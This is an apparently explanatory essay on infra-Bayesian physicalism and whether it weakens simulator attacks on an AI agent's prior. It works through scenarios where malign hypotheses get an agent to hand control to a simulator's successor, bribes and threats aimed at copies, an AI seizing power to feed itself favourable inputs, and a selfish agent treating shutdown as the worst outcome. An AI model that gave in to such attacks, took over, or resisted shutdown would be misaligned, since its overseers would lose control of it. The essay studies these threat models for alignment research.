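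Ordinary probabilities also cause trouble when an agent considers its own choices. If it is certain that it will raise its left hand, supposing that it raises its right hand instead leaves only the empty contribution, which has no weight anywhere. That contribution has an expected loss of zero, so the action the agent was sure it would not take looks perfect. To compare its options, the agent has to start without probabilities for its own behaviour.

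### Finer descriptions and mixtures

Kosoy and Appel say they did not derive the two conditions from the idea of running a program. They justify the definition mainly by its mathematical properties, which they prove for finite sets. Ignoring α in the transform recovers the original hypothesis exactly, so the transform adds information about computations without changing any belief about physics.

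Describing the same world in more detail, for example in atoms instead of everyday objects, can reveal more running programs and never hides any. Detail unrelated to computations makes no difference, so adding a random pattern of dust to the description of the lamp reveals no new running programs.

Mixing hypotheses takes more care, because it can hide the fact that the universe runs a program. Suppose that in one hypothesis the lamp is on exactly when the program outputs 1, and in another exactly when it outputs 0. In both, the universe runs the program. If an agent gives the two hypotheses equal probability and keeps no record of which one holds, the lamp is on with probability 1/2 whatever the program outputs, so its state no longer depends on the output. Kosoy and Appel therefore apply the transform to each hypothesis separately, drop the physical states, and then mix the results according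 to the prior.

With infinitely many physical states, the transform can be discontinuous. Suppose output 0 puts a pointer at one exact position and output 1 puts it slightly to the right. However small the gap, the two positions differ, so the universe runs the program, but it no longer does when the gap is zero. Kosoy and Appel expect a weaker kind of continuity to hold, but the theorems in the 2021 article do not cover the infinite case.

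### Looking for one's own source code

The agent is a program, G. Its input is a history h, the sequence of actions and observations so far, and its output G(h) is the next action. The agent can know its own code through quining, a standard trick that lets a program obtain a copy of its own text. So it can apply the question about the lamp to itself. If the physical world depends on G(h), the universe runs the agent on that history, and somewhere in the universe the agent sees what h describes.

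In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent first supposes that it would lift its left hand if it saw a red room, and then supposes that it would lift its right hand instead. If the hypothesis predicts a different physical world in the two cases, it predicts that the agent will see a red room.

Suppose the agent is about to enter a room that is red or green, and will lift its left or right hand in response. Its four possible policies are LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the response to red and the second the response to green. In one hypothesis, the room is red and a robot's arms carry out whatever G outputs on red. If the left hand goes up, the transform gives α = {LL, LR}. Both policies in α respond to red with the left hand, so the universe runs the agent on the red room. They differ on green, so the agent's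 response to green may have no physical effect.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the same method to a harder case, a quantum world. Its toy agent has a policy and a memory tape, acts on a quantum system, and records what it observes. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. For each policy, it assigns the standard quantum probabilities to the results of each kind of measurement, but assumes nothing about the joint probabilities of results from different kinds. The bridge transform then yields the agent's beliefs about which copies of itself exist in that universe and what is recorded on their tapes.

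Under this method, a physicalist agent also doesn't count copies of itself that see the same thing. Filan asked whether the agent should think it is ten times as likely to be in a universe with ten copies of it as in a universe with one. Kosoy said no, because for this agent there is no such thing as the number of copies. The transform records which outputs physics determines, and eighty machines that run G on the same history determine the same output as one machine.

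She defended this with a series of cases. Two servers running an AI in different rooms seem to be two copies of it, and they probably still are if someone moves them into the same room. It is much less clear how many copies there are when one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against cosmic-ray errors, or when a computer has thicker wires. Copies with different histories are a separate case, since a universe may run the agent on both the red room and the green one. How much each of these copies matters to the agent depends on its loss function.

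### What the agent can care about

A loss function measures how bad each outcome is. Defining losses on physical states is difficult because each hypothesis has its own kind of physical state. If an agent wanted paperclips, every hypothesis would need to include a translation from quantum fields into paperclips. Kosoy and Appel point out that this translation would be another bridge rule, with the same weaknesses. Simulators could write a picture of the valued objects into simple parts of their own physics. The agent would also take seriously a law under which the fine-structure constant doubles as soon as all paperclips are red, a variant of the towel example.

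The loss L is therefore defined on computations. It depends only on the outputs of programs (y) and on which outputs physics fixes (α). A selfish agent cares about the histories on which the universe runs the agent's code. A physicalist agent that wants paperclips cares about computations that simulate a world with many paperclips.

Kosoy told Filan that such an agent therefore sees no difference in value between a thing and a simulation of it. A quantum world that simulates a classical one and a classical world that simulates a quantum one are equally good if they run the same computations with the same outputs. So the agent cannot dismiss a simulation as less real, although people who doubt that they should obey simulators may want to.

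### Real memories and fake ones

To compare policies, the agent supposes that it follows each one in turn. Kosoy and Appel reject the simplest way to do this, which is to suppose that G(h) equals π(h), the action that the policy π prescribes, for every history h. Their reason is that someone might run the agent with false memories. If the agent also judged a policy by what it would do with false memories, it could never rely on its memory and so could not learn.

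Their alternative, which they call the fair counterfactual, holds a policy responsible for its action on a history only in two circumstances:

- The universe ran the agent on every earlier stage of the history, and at each stage the agent chose the action that the history records.
- The history is consistent with the true outputs of programs. The agent has a computer for experiments, and if the history records that a program returned 7, the program must really output 7.

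Filan wondered whether sleep or a general anaesthetic would break the first requirement. Kosoy said that it wouldn't, because the agent's input is only a sequence of actions and observations. If the sequence resumes where it left off, the agent's history is continuous, whatever happened to its hardware in between. A simulator does break the requirement if it starts a copy in the middle of its supposed life, unless the same universe also ran the earlier stages. It also breaks the requirement if it gives the copy memories of actions the copy would not have taken. The agent treats such a copy's actions as external events that it does not control.

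The rule offers little protection against a simulator that runs the agent's history from the start. In the attack on Kappa, Mu can start its simulation at the beginning and supply every observation in order, so all of the copy's memories are real in the required sense. The definition is also provisional. In 2021, Kosoy and Appel had one result in its favour, that the counterfactual depends only on what a policy does on histories that could occur under that policy.

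### The loss of a policy

The agent can now give each policy a single number. Let the prior assign hypothesis Θᵢ the probability ζ(i). For each hypothesis, the agent takes the bridge transform, keeps the contributions that fit policy π under the fair counterfactual, and finds the highest expected loss among them. Then it adds up the results, weighted by the prior:

Loss(π) = Σᵢ ζ(i) · max { θ(L) : θ ∈ Br(Θᵢ) and θ fits π }

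The agent follows the policy with the lowest total. The formula has no step in which the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the likelihood of an observation and rescales. Instead, the agent decides in advance what it would do on every history, which is why Kosoy calls the formalism updateless.

The agent in the red and green rooms example has two hypotheses. Hypothesis A has a prior probability of 0.6. Under it, the room is red, and the loss is 0 for lifting the left hand and 10 for lifting the right. Hypothesis B has a prior probability of 0.4. Under it, the room is green, and the loss is 5 for the left hand and 1 for the right.

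| Policy (red, green) | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Left, right | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Right, left | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Right, right | 6 | 0.4 | 6.4 |

The best policy is to lift the left hand in a red room and the right hand in a green one. Changing the response to red alters the total by 6, whatever the agent does in a green room. Hypothesis B doesn't affect that difference, because its universe never runs the agent on a red room. An agent that sees red therefore acts as if it had ruled out B.

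If B instead made the room red once in a hundred times, it would influence the response to red with a weight of 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004. Bayes' rule would multiply the same two numbers. The two methods give different results when the response to red matters in a universe where the agent never sees a red room in the ordinary way. Suppose a predictor in B works out how the agent would respond to red and imposes a penalty accordingly. The response then has physical effects in B, and the agent takes them into account even while it is looking at a red wall.

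A hypothesis in which the agent never exists adds the same amount to the loss of every policy, so the agent can ignore it. For the same reason, a theory about the agent's origins has more influence on its choices if it makes the agent's existence probable than if it makes it unlikely. For most loss functions, a hypothesis also has little influence if its universe runs the agent on nearly every possible history, since everything happens there whatever the agent decides.

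Likewise, the influence of a malign hypothesis on a decision is its prior weight times how much the decision changes the losses under that hypothesis.

Kosoy and Appel also score agents. An agent's score is the negative logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the policy the agent's code produces. In base 2, a score of 20 means that about one random policy in a million does at least as well. They see no obvious way to define a perfect agent analogous to AIXI, since the score cannot be infinite. They expect that a program that reads its own code and searches through policies by brute force could reach any finite score, once someone extends the theory to infinite time. The formula does not specify the prior ζ. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior but, as Kosoy told Filan, their article does not explicitly define one for physicalist hypotheses.

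### Cartesian worlds as a special case

A new theory of agents should agree with the old one wherever the old one works. Kosoy and Appel prove that their formula gives the Cartesian answer in worlds that have a clean boundary between agent and environment.

The construction starts from a Cartesian hypothesis, which assigns each policy a set of distributions over complete sequences of actions and observations. The translation treats these sequences as the physical states and the policies as the computational universes. The translated hypothesis combines complete Knightian uncertainty about the policy with the original predictions. Under the bridge transform, the universe runs the agent on exactly the histories that occur. If a history departs from the actual sequence at some observation, two policies can respond to it differently and still produce the same actual sequence, so the physical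 state does not determine that response.

It follows that a selfish physicalist agent assigns each policy the same worst-case expected loss as the Cartesian agent does. This result, Corollary 4.3, assumes that the agent's computer reports true outputs and that the hypothesis amounts to a set of ordinary environments, in which what happens next depends on what the agent has actually done.

Corollary 4.5 extends the result to agents that can run other programs on the computer. It also assumes that those programs are not entangled with the agent's own choices, meaning that the agent's beliefs about the programs do not depend on its policy and the programs' outputs do not limit which policies are available to it. This assumption fails if one of the programs simulates the agent. A physicalist agent that simulates itself, unlike a Cartesian agent, expects to have the simulated experiences.

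The agreement also fails when a predictor simulates a selfish physicalist agent in a situation that never arises, because the agent counts the simulated loss as its own. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artefact and think that agents with unselfish loss functions should be able to avoid it, but they left the proof to later work. Both corollaries therefore apply only to worlds in which nobody simulates the agent, so they don't cover the acausal attack, which involves simulating it.

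## How much of the simulators' advantage is left without bridge rules?

Kosoy and Appel's case against the simulators is an informal argument, which takes up two cautious sentences near the end of the 2021 article. Attacks on physicalist agents "are still possible", they write, but malign hypotheses are "not overwhelmingly likely compared to the true hypothesis", which should allow a defence by consensus. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

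1. Simulators owe their huge advantage over a Cartesian agent to the bridge rule, which the true hypothesis has to state in full and the malign hypothesis can replace with a short address.
2. Physicalist hypotheses contain no bridge rule, and nothing else that costs as many bits and does the same work.
3. The rest of the true hypothesis is about as long as the rest of the malign one.
4. Simulators who copy the agent's inputs gain no new advantage that makes up for the lost one.
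5. If the two hypotheses have roughly equal weight, a consensus rule can stop the simulators from steering the agent.

Premises 1 to 4 support the lost-advantage claim, and a defence needs premise 5 as well.

### Where the advantage comes from

Kosoy used to think the bridge rule mattered less. In 2021, some months before the physicalism article, she and Christiano discussed simulators in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post by Michael Cohen. She began by arguing that if the laws of our universe become much shorter to state once we suppose that somebody is simulating it, we are very probably in a simulation and have larger worries than AI. Otherwise, malign hypotheses have no great advantage.

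Christiano replied that a program can predict well by working out which aspects of reality matter for its predictions and attending to those, so its success wouldn't show that reality works that way. Kosoy later withdrew the dilemma. She accepted that a malign hypothesis can explain very well why an AI finds itself at a point that suits an attack, and that this explanation makes the bridge rule much shorter, though the laws of physics need not get any shorter.

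Her first remedy kept the Cartesian agent and changed its prior. It would use a simplicity prior for the laws of physics and a second prior for the bridge rule, which would allow complicated rules as long as they were easy to compute. Every hypothesis could then have a complicated bridge rule, so simulators would gain little by shortening theirs. Christiano found the approach frightening because he thought the bridge rule was only one of several predictable faults in such a prior, and an attacker could exploit any fault the designers had missed. Physicalism removes the bridge rule altogether, but it does nothing about the other faults Christiano had in mind.

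### The count without bridge rules

In the earlier example, with its invented numbers, the laws of physics took 1,000 bits in each universe, Kappa's bridge rule took 500 and Mu's output channel took 100. A physicalist agent in Kappa's place only has to compare the two universes.

| | True hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Bridge rule or output channel | none | none |
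| Starting weight for a physicalist agent | 2^(−1,000) | 2^(−1,000) |
| Starting weight for a Cartesian agent | 2^(−1,500) | 2^(−1,100) |

The true hypothesis gains 500 bits of weight and the malign one gains 100, so odds of 2^400 to 1 in favor of the malign hypothesis become even.

In general, let P be the length of our laws, P′ the length of Mu's, B the length of the bridge rule and C the length of the output channel. The malign hypothesis leads by (P + B) − (P′ + C) bits against a Cartesian agent and by P − P′ bits against a physicalist one. Switching to physicalism therefore reduces the lead by B − C bits, here 400, whatever the laws are. The odds become even only if the two sets of laws are equally long. If Mu's laws were ten bits shorter than ours, the malign hypothesis would still start out about a thousand times as probable as the true one.

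The premise that nothing replaces the bridge rule is harder to check. Kosoy and Appel's intuition is that the agent already knows it is a running copy of the program G, whereas a Cartesian agent has to learn from its data that it is a robot rather than, say, a cloud of dust. The 500 bits in the example encode this information, which an agent that starts with its own source code doesn't need to learn.

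But even when G is known, the hypothesis must still imply that certain events in silicon depend on G's output. There seem to be two ways to do this. The dependence may follow from the laws themselves, in the sense that anyone who worked out what the laws imply would find a machine running G. In that case it adds no bits in either universe, and the table is right. Otherwise, the hypothesis has to specify the dependence separately, using D bits for our universe and D′ bits for Mu's. The lead then becomes (P + D) − (P′ + D′), and if D is much larger than D′, part of the old advantage returns. Mu might even try to bring this about by feeding G's outputs into some easily described part of its physics.

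In their treatment of the towel, Kosoy and Appel estimate that a hypothesis in which the laws of physics have an exception for one agent's experiences needs about as many extra bits as the agent's source code. If so, there is no short way to specify that the electron spins in Mu's universe follow G, because the specification would have to include G, and an advanced AI is a very long program. A simplicity prior would then favour hypotheses in which the dependence follows from the laws. This makes the premise plausible, but it is a guess about a prior that the 2021 article leaves undefined.

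### What copying still achieves

Mu copies a Cartesian agent's inputs so that a short program will predict them. For a physicalist agent, the complexity of Mu's universe is the number of bits needed to describe its laws. It doesn't depend on how short a program could read the agent's observations out of that universe, so it is the same whether Mu writes the observations into electron spins, prints them on paper or does nothing.

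Copying makes Mu's universe relevant to the agent's choices. If Mu runs G on the history h, its universe depends on G(h), so the agent's response to h can change the losses there. If Mu doesn't run G on h, the malign hypothesis has no effect on that response. So copying lets the malign hypothesis's existing prior weight affect the agent's response, but can't increase that weight.

Mu also has more to do without bridge rules. In the attack that Appel describes, Mu only has to simulate Kappa's surroundings, because the malign hypothesis enters Kappa's actions at the chosen address. Physicalist hypotheses have no such address. The agent's actions affect Mu's universe only if something there computes them, so Mu must run G or work out its output in some other way. This takes more computing power, though a simplicity prior doesn't penalise Mu for that. Mu must also know the agent's code, or at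 least how the code behaves. Mu could obtain the code by simulating the history in which people on Earth write it.

### Universes with no agent and universes with too many

Hypotheses in which the agent doesn't exist don't affect its choice, so simulators need more than a simple universe to influence the agent. Suppose a lifeless universe has a prior weight of 0.98, while the true and malign hypotheses have 0.01 each. The agent then chooses as though the true and malign hypotheses had weights of 0.5 each.

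If a universe has only some probability of running the agent on h, its influence shrinks in proportion to that probability. In the earlier example, Mu's one per cent chance of attempting the attack and its million possible targets penalized the malign hypothesis by about 27 bits, which hardly mattered there. If the two hypotheses start from even odds, the same penalty leaves the malign one with about 1/134,000,000 of the true one's influence.

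That figure overstates the physicalist agent's protection, because the true hypothesis incurs a similar penalty. Our laws may also make it improbable that anyone on Earth ever builds this particular program and that it sees this particular history. If Mu finds the history by running our physics once, it is no more likely to produce the right one than our universe was, and the 27 bits remain as a net penalty. If it runs a million different Earths, it could recover up to 20 of those bits. The comparison therefore also depends on how likely each universe is to contain the agent, and there are no estimates of this for either universe.

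Mu can gain only so much by running more histories, because a universe that runs the agent on nearly all of them usually loses its influence on the agent's decision. For example, an agent might want to see a green light and have two buttons to choose from. In a universe that runs it on every possible sequence of observations, one copy sees green and another sees red whichever button it presses. In the 2021 formalism, a selfish agent's loss is that of its best-off copy, which sees green in either case, so the hypothesis that the agent is in this universe gives it no reason to prefer one button.

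Without this effect, physicalism would have a serious problem, because a prior that favors short descriptions would give far more weight to a universe that only runs every program in turn than to the true hypothesis. Such a universe has a very short description, probably much shorter than that of our laws of physics, and it runs G on every history.

According to a footnote in the article, these crowded universes still keep their influence if the loss depends on the agent's actions but not on its observations. For example, an agent that dislikes the act of pressing the left button suffers a loss whenever its policy has it press the button, even in a universe where every observation follows every action. Kosoy and Appel consider such loss functions contrived. An agent with ordinary goals would not have one, because those goals concern what happens after it acts.

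Mu gains nothing by repeating the same history, because a physicalist agent does not count how many copies share a history. Within a single universe, the agent therefore can't reason from the number of simulations the way Matolcsi's Oracle did. But each additional kind of universe that contains simulators still adds its own weight.

### Why even odds are not enough

Suppose all the premises about description length hold, and the agent gives the true and malign hypotheses a weight of 0.5 each. It can take an irreversible action, such as handing control to a successor that works for Mu. The action raises the loss by 0.2 on Earth but lowers it by 0.3 in the simulation, where Mu punishes agents that refuse.

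| | Loss under the true hypothesis | Loss under the malign hypothesis | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Hand over control | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The agent hands over control, and with these losses it would do so whenever the malign hypothesis had a weight above 0.4. In general, if the malign hypothesis has weight w, and handing over control increases the loss by c on Earth and reduces it by s in the simulation, the agent does so when w × s is greater than (1 − w) × c.

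If all losses lie between 0 and 1, then s is at most 1, and the agent won't take an action that adds 0.2 to the loss on Earth as long as w is below one sixth. This gives some protection, but on a scale that runs from the best possible universe to the worst, even a catastrophe on Earth might add much less than 0.2.

Planning for the worst case doesn't help an infra-Bayesian agent here, because it does so only within each hypothesis. An agent that also took the worst case across hypotheses would still give in to the threat, because its worst-case loss is 0.9 if it refuses and 0.7 if it hands over control.

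A consensus rule would protect the agent, as long as a safe action remains when the rule forbids all others. The agent would refuse to hand over control no matter how much Mu threatened, because doing so is harmful under the true hypothesis.

### Consensus rules

Two consensus rules from early 2021 have been worked out in enough detail to show what the weights must be. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. It builds on a pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter had described the year before. The imitator holds many models of the demonstrator and updates their weights by Bayes' rule each time the demonstrator acts. Before each action, it goes through three steps:

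1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those above it.
2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of the remaining models assigns.
3. It chooses an action with these probabilities. If the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to act instead.

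For example, suppose two models remain. One gives actions a and b probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator takes a with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.1, and asks for help with probability 0.3. If one of the two models is correct, the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the demonstrator would, so a malign model can make it ask for help more often but can't make it take a disastrous action.

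All this depends on the correct model staying in the set. Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight, and they recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w. They also prove that the questions become rarer over time. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of possible actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A| × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

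If simulators had an advantage of 2^400 over the truth, w would be about 2^(−400) and α would have to be even smaller. The limit on questions would then exceed 2^1,600, so the theorem's guarantee would have no practical value. If w were 0.5, an α of 0.005 would keep the correct model with at least 99 per cent probability, and the limit for two actions would be just under a billion. The imitator may need far fewer questions than the theorem's limit. In a toy example, it learned to choose restaurants for the demanding clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million models and an α of 10^(−14). The limit for this example is above 10^44, but the imitator asked about 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client ever left.

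In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy proposed a simpler rule for a predictor that must predict whether its user would answer 0 or 1. All its hypotheses make definite predictions. The designers assume that the correct hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε. The predictor discards every hypothesis with a weight below δ. It then adds up the weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and of those that predict 1. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other answer, it gives the favoured answer. Otherwise it asks the user and discards every hypothesis that was wrong.

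A margin greater than ε means that the harmless hypotheses would have given the same answer without the malign ones. Kosoy also assumed that a predictor with only harmless hypotheses is safe, and that asking the user never makes matters worse. She noted that the first assumption still needs a formal justification and that the second is open to question.

The predictor asks on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. While the surviving hypotheses have much more weight than ε, it asks only when they are almost evenly split, so each answer removes about half of their weight. Once the remaining weight is close to ε, at most about ε/δ hypotheses are left, and each question eliminates at least one.

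With the invented bit counts, the Cartesian agent's weights make ε 2^(−1,100) and δ 2^(−1,500), so the predictor may need about 1,100 questions followed by another 2^400. The physicalist agent's weights make both numbers 2^(−1,000), so the predictor needs about 1,000 questions and then perhaps one more. This is the clearest sense in which removing the bridge rule would make consensus possible. The odds don't have to be exactly even. If a million malign universes had laws as short as ours, the predictor might need a million questions in the later phase, which is a lot but conceivable.

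### The price of asking

Christiano agreed that Kosoy's rule gives the number of questions such a predictor needs if people behave predictably. If they behave partly at random, he expected the number to grow with the square of ε/δ, so that a million questions would become a trillion, because malign hypotheses that shift probabilities only slightly would be harder to detect. He also thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2^100 or more, but he was discussing Cartesian priors, before infra-Bayesian physicalism existed.

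Cohen had earlier used a different example to show why a cautious learner may have to ask so many questions. Suppose there are 100 models of the user, one of which is correct, and 100 dangerous decisions. At one of these decisions, the 99 wrong models all recommend the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, 98 of them agree with the correct model and the remaining one predicts that the right action would be catastrophic. Every decision looks the same to the learner, with one model against 99, so it has to ask every time. Cohen considered this much coordination unrealistic, because most wrong models fail quickly on ordinary data. He thought that the number of questions would eventually depend on the weight of the correct model relative to the treacherous ones, which is the ratio that physicalism is supposed to improve.

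Asking also takes time, and Christiano worried that many well-behaved AI systems might all stop and wait at once. Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that would work out how to organise the rest. Christiano also objected that an efficient AI may run only its best hypothesis most of the time, so checking it against ε/δ others would multiply the computation needed for every decision. Kosoy thought that efficient algorithms could probably consider several plausible hypotheses at once, but she didn't yet have such an algorithm.

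Asking the user questions works well in these schemes because the answers can expose a false hypothesis. If Mu's simulated user gives the same answer as the real one, Mu has changed nothing. If the answers differ, the predictor on Earth discards the malign hypothesis. A rule that permits actions based on hypotheses about their consequences lacks this advantage. Suppose that under the malign hypothesis, Mu will punish the agent for building a dam. If the agent may act only when the action is acceptable under every hypothesis with enough weight, it doesn't build the dam, so it never learns that no punishment would have followed. Mu can therefore stop the agent from doing something useful for as long as the rule is in force, though it can't make the agent do anything this way.

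A physicalist agent would need its own rule, because both 2021 rules eliminate or demote hypotheses as the data come in, whereas a physicalist agent chooses a whole policy in advance and keeps every hypothesis at its prior weight. A physicalist rule might use, for each history, only the hypotheses whose universes run the agent on that history. It would also have to specify how much harm is unacceptable and which action is the safe default. Kosoy and Appel's article does not construct such a rule.

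## Can simulators sway the agent through the copies they run?

So far, the simulators have exploited the agent's doubt about which universe it is in, but they could also try to influence an agent that has no such doubt. Suppose the agent is certain that its universe contains both Earth, where people built it, and a distant civilisation that runs a copy of it. The original and the copy have the same history up to some decision, so they must make the same choice. The simulators can then treat their copy well or badly, depending on what it chose.

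Whether the agent cares how simulators treat its copies depends on its loss function. For a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experience, Kosoy and Appel had to specify what counts when several copies of it lead different lives.

### The best-off copy sets the loss

A selfish Cartesian agent assigns a loss to every complete sequence of actions and observations, up to the end of its allotted time. Definition 3.1 in the 2021 article converts this into a physicalist loss in three steps:

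1. List the experienced histories. These are the ones on which the universe runs the agent at every stage, with the agent taking the recorded actions and its computer reporting true results.
2. For each experienced history, find the worst complete sequence that begins with it.
3. Take the lowest of these losses.

In symbols, where h is an experienced history and d is a complete sequence that begins with h:

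L_phys(y, α) = min over h of ( max over d of L(d) )

If the universe runs a single copy of the agent for its full span, the result is the ordinary Cartesian loss. If the copy stops early, the agent calculates the loss from the worst possible continuation. If there are several copies with different lives, only the best-off copy determines the loss.

### A bribe works where a threat fails

Suppose the simulators want the agent to hand over control of Earth, and they give their copy of the agent a wonderful life if it obeys and a terrible one if it refuses. Losses run from 0 to 1, and the original agent loses 0.6 if it refuses and 0.9 if it obeys. The numbers are invented and Kosoy and Appel do not discuss this case, but the scores follow from their definition.

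| | Original's loss | Copy's loss | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refuse | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The agent obeys, and the harm to the original does not affect the score. Obeying would score 0.1 even if the original lost everything.

The punishment alone wouldn't change the agent's choice. If the simulators treated an obedient copy no better than the original, obeying would score 0.9 and refusing 0.6, so the agent would refuse, as it would without simulators. The punishment doesn't strengthen the bribe either, because refusing would still score 0.6 if the simulators gave a disobedient copy the same life as the original. They only have to make the wonderful life conditional on obedience. If they provided it regardless, both options would score 0.1 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either.

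The agent must also be confident that the simulators will run the copy. Suppose they run it with probability p and otherwise do nothing. Obeying then has an expected loss of 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p), which is below 0.6 only if p is above 0.375. If the hypothesis leaves Knightian uncertainty about whether they will run the copy, the agent plans for the case in which nobody does, and it refuses. A bribe therefore works only if the laws of the universe make it predictable that the simulators will run the copy.

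Punishment did work in the earlier example, where Mu threatened the agent from another universe. That universe didn't contain the original agent on Earth, so the punished copy was the best-off one there. Such a threat fails only when the agent has a better life somewhere in the same universe.

A selfish physicalist agent can also bribe itself. In later notes, Kosoy noted that an AI built to make accurate forecasts could take over the world and then run its own program on inputs that show its forecasts coming true. Two AIs set to debate each other could seize power together, then run each debater's program on inputs showing that it had won. Simulators would have to offer such an agent more than it could arrange for itself, but that would not make the agent safe for its makers. Kosoy concluded that using physicalism to stop acausal attacks would be counterproductive for most alignment schemes,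 except those in which the AI learns its users' values.

### Why more computation never makes things worse

Kosoy and Appel call Definition 3.1 somewhat arbitrary, and a selfish agent could use a different rule for its copies. But in the 2021 formalism, any such rule must obey the monotonicity principle, under which an agent's loss never rises when the universe runs more computations. Kosoy described the principle to Filan as "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework".

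The requirement comes from the asymmetry in the bridge transform, which never rules out that a program is running. Suppose an agent has a loss of 0.8 if the universe runs a program that simulates a suffering person, and 0.2 if it doesn't. Whatever the agent does, the program might be running somewhere. Kosoy suggested to Filan that this could be on some level finer than quantum fields. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it always expects a loss of 0.8 and has no reason to prevent the suffering. If the program instead simulates a happy person, and the loss is 0.2 if it runs and 0.8 if it doesn't, the agent can reduce its worst-case loss to 0.2 by making sure the program runs, so the preference still affects its choices.

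Kosoy and Appel prove that any loss function can be made monotone without changing the worst-case expected loss of any hypothesis. They do this by replacing each of the function's values with the highest loss that could result from running further computations. An agent given a loss function that violates the principle will therefore behave as if it had been given the monotone version.

The principle also gives a general reason why threats fail. Suppose the agent refuses and the simulators respond by running a tormented copy. If they change nothing else, the copy only adds to the computations the universe runs, so it can't increase the agent's loss. This is true of every monotone loss function, selfish or not. The simulators can hurt the agent only by withholding something good they would otherwise have provided.

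The same principle has some unwelcome results. Death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, which Kosoy and Appel say is an obstacle to getting such an agent to shut down. The agent also never sees another copy of itself as a loss, however miserable that copy's life. For an unselfish agent, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything it values, and adding a separate world never makes things worse overall.

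One critic imagined an agent that can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it supposes that tiny copies of this torture already exist inside quarks. If identical copies add little or no badness, one more hardly matters. The agent doesn't suppose that the quarks also contain the ice cream, because that would be good, so it accepts the deal. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent considers it possible that any computation whatsoever is running somewhere. She and Appel made that assumption because it gives hypotheses convenient properties when the agent refines its description of the world. She conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but nobody knows whether they are necessary.

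### Four possible responses

Kosoy and Appel saw that people seem to have preferences that break the principle, since we can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. They offered four responses, roughly in order of plausibility:

- Perfect physicalists obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists, and evolution had no need to make us so. We may need a theory of Cartesian agents in a physicalist universe, perhaps with an extra rule that predicts which of several copies "I" will experience being.
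- The formalism contains a mistake. One could avoid monotonicity by keeping only the parts of the bridge transform in which the fewest computations run, but they expected that this would damage the agent's ability to learn.
- No agent has died before, so it can't be sure what follows. If its prior gives some weight to an afterlife, it will rank death above the worst possible outcome. A person who prefers death to great suffering may simply have a prior of this kind.
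- The principle is right, and we should accept its consequences.

The appeal to an afterlife would give simulators an opening, because they could provide one by continuing the agent's history after the original stops.

Kosoy and Appel also argued that a monotone AI might do little harm in practice. It would choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal had already gone wrong. It might create several worlds, some good and some bad, though it would usually have no incentive to do so. But they noted that an AI that has to satisfy several users might build one world for Alice and another for Bob without accounting for atrocities against Bob in Alice's world. A year later, Kosoy still considered the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism.

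### Lifting the requirement

Ogren's 2025 restatement replaces the 2021 transform with a "conservative bridge transform", which removes the monotonicity principle. Ogren credits the mathematics to Kosoy. The construction starts from the contributions that the 2021 transform allows and changes them as follows:

1. Keep only the contributions in which physics leaves as much as possible open about the outputs of programs.
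2. Add every contribution that results from swapping one computational universe for another that physics leaves open.
3. Add all mixtures and limit points, and everything that results from lowering the weights, so that the result is an ultracontribution again.

Under this transform, the universe runs a program only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. In the earlier lamp example, the 2021 transform allowed the program to be running with probability one, while the conservative transform allows a probability of at most one half. If the lamp ignores the program, switching to the conservative transform lowers the maximum from one to zero.

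An agent can now prefer that a program not run, and a selfish agent no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy. Ogren mentions this but doesn't examine what it means for threats. The table below uses the bribe example to show what can happen. "Reward only" means that a disobedient copy gets the same 0.6 as the original, and "punishment only" means that an obedient copy gets the same 0.9. The numbers in brackets are the scores for obeying and refusing.

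| | Best-off copy | Average copy | Worst-off copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and punishment | Obey (0.1, 0.6) | Obey (0.5, 0.8) | Obey (0.9, 1.0) |
| Reward only | Obey (0.1, 0.6) | Obey (0.5, 0.6) | Refuse (0.9, 0.6) |
| Punishment only | Refuse (0.9, 0.6) | Refuse (0.9, 0.8) | Obey (0.9, 1.0) |

Threats therefore work again if the agent gives enough weight to copies that are badly off. An agent that judges outcomes by its worst-off copy ignores the bribe and gives in to the threat of punishment, the reverse of what the 2021 agent does.

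An agent that averages over its copies resists when the simulators punish only one, but they can run more. Identical copies count once, so each has to see something slightly different after the decision. With three punished copies, obeying and refusing both score 0.9. With four, refusing scores 0.92, which is worse, so the agent obeys.

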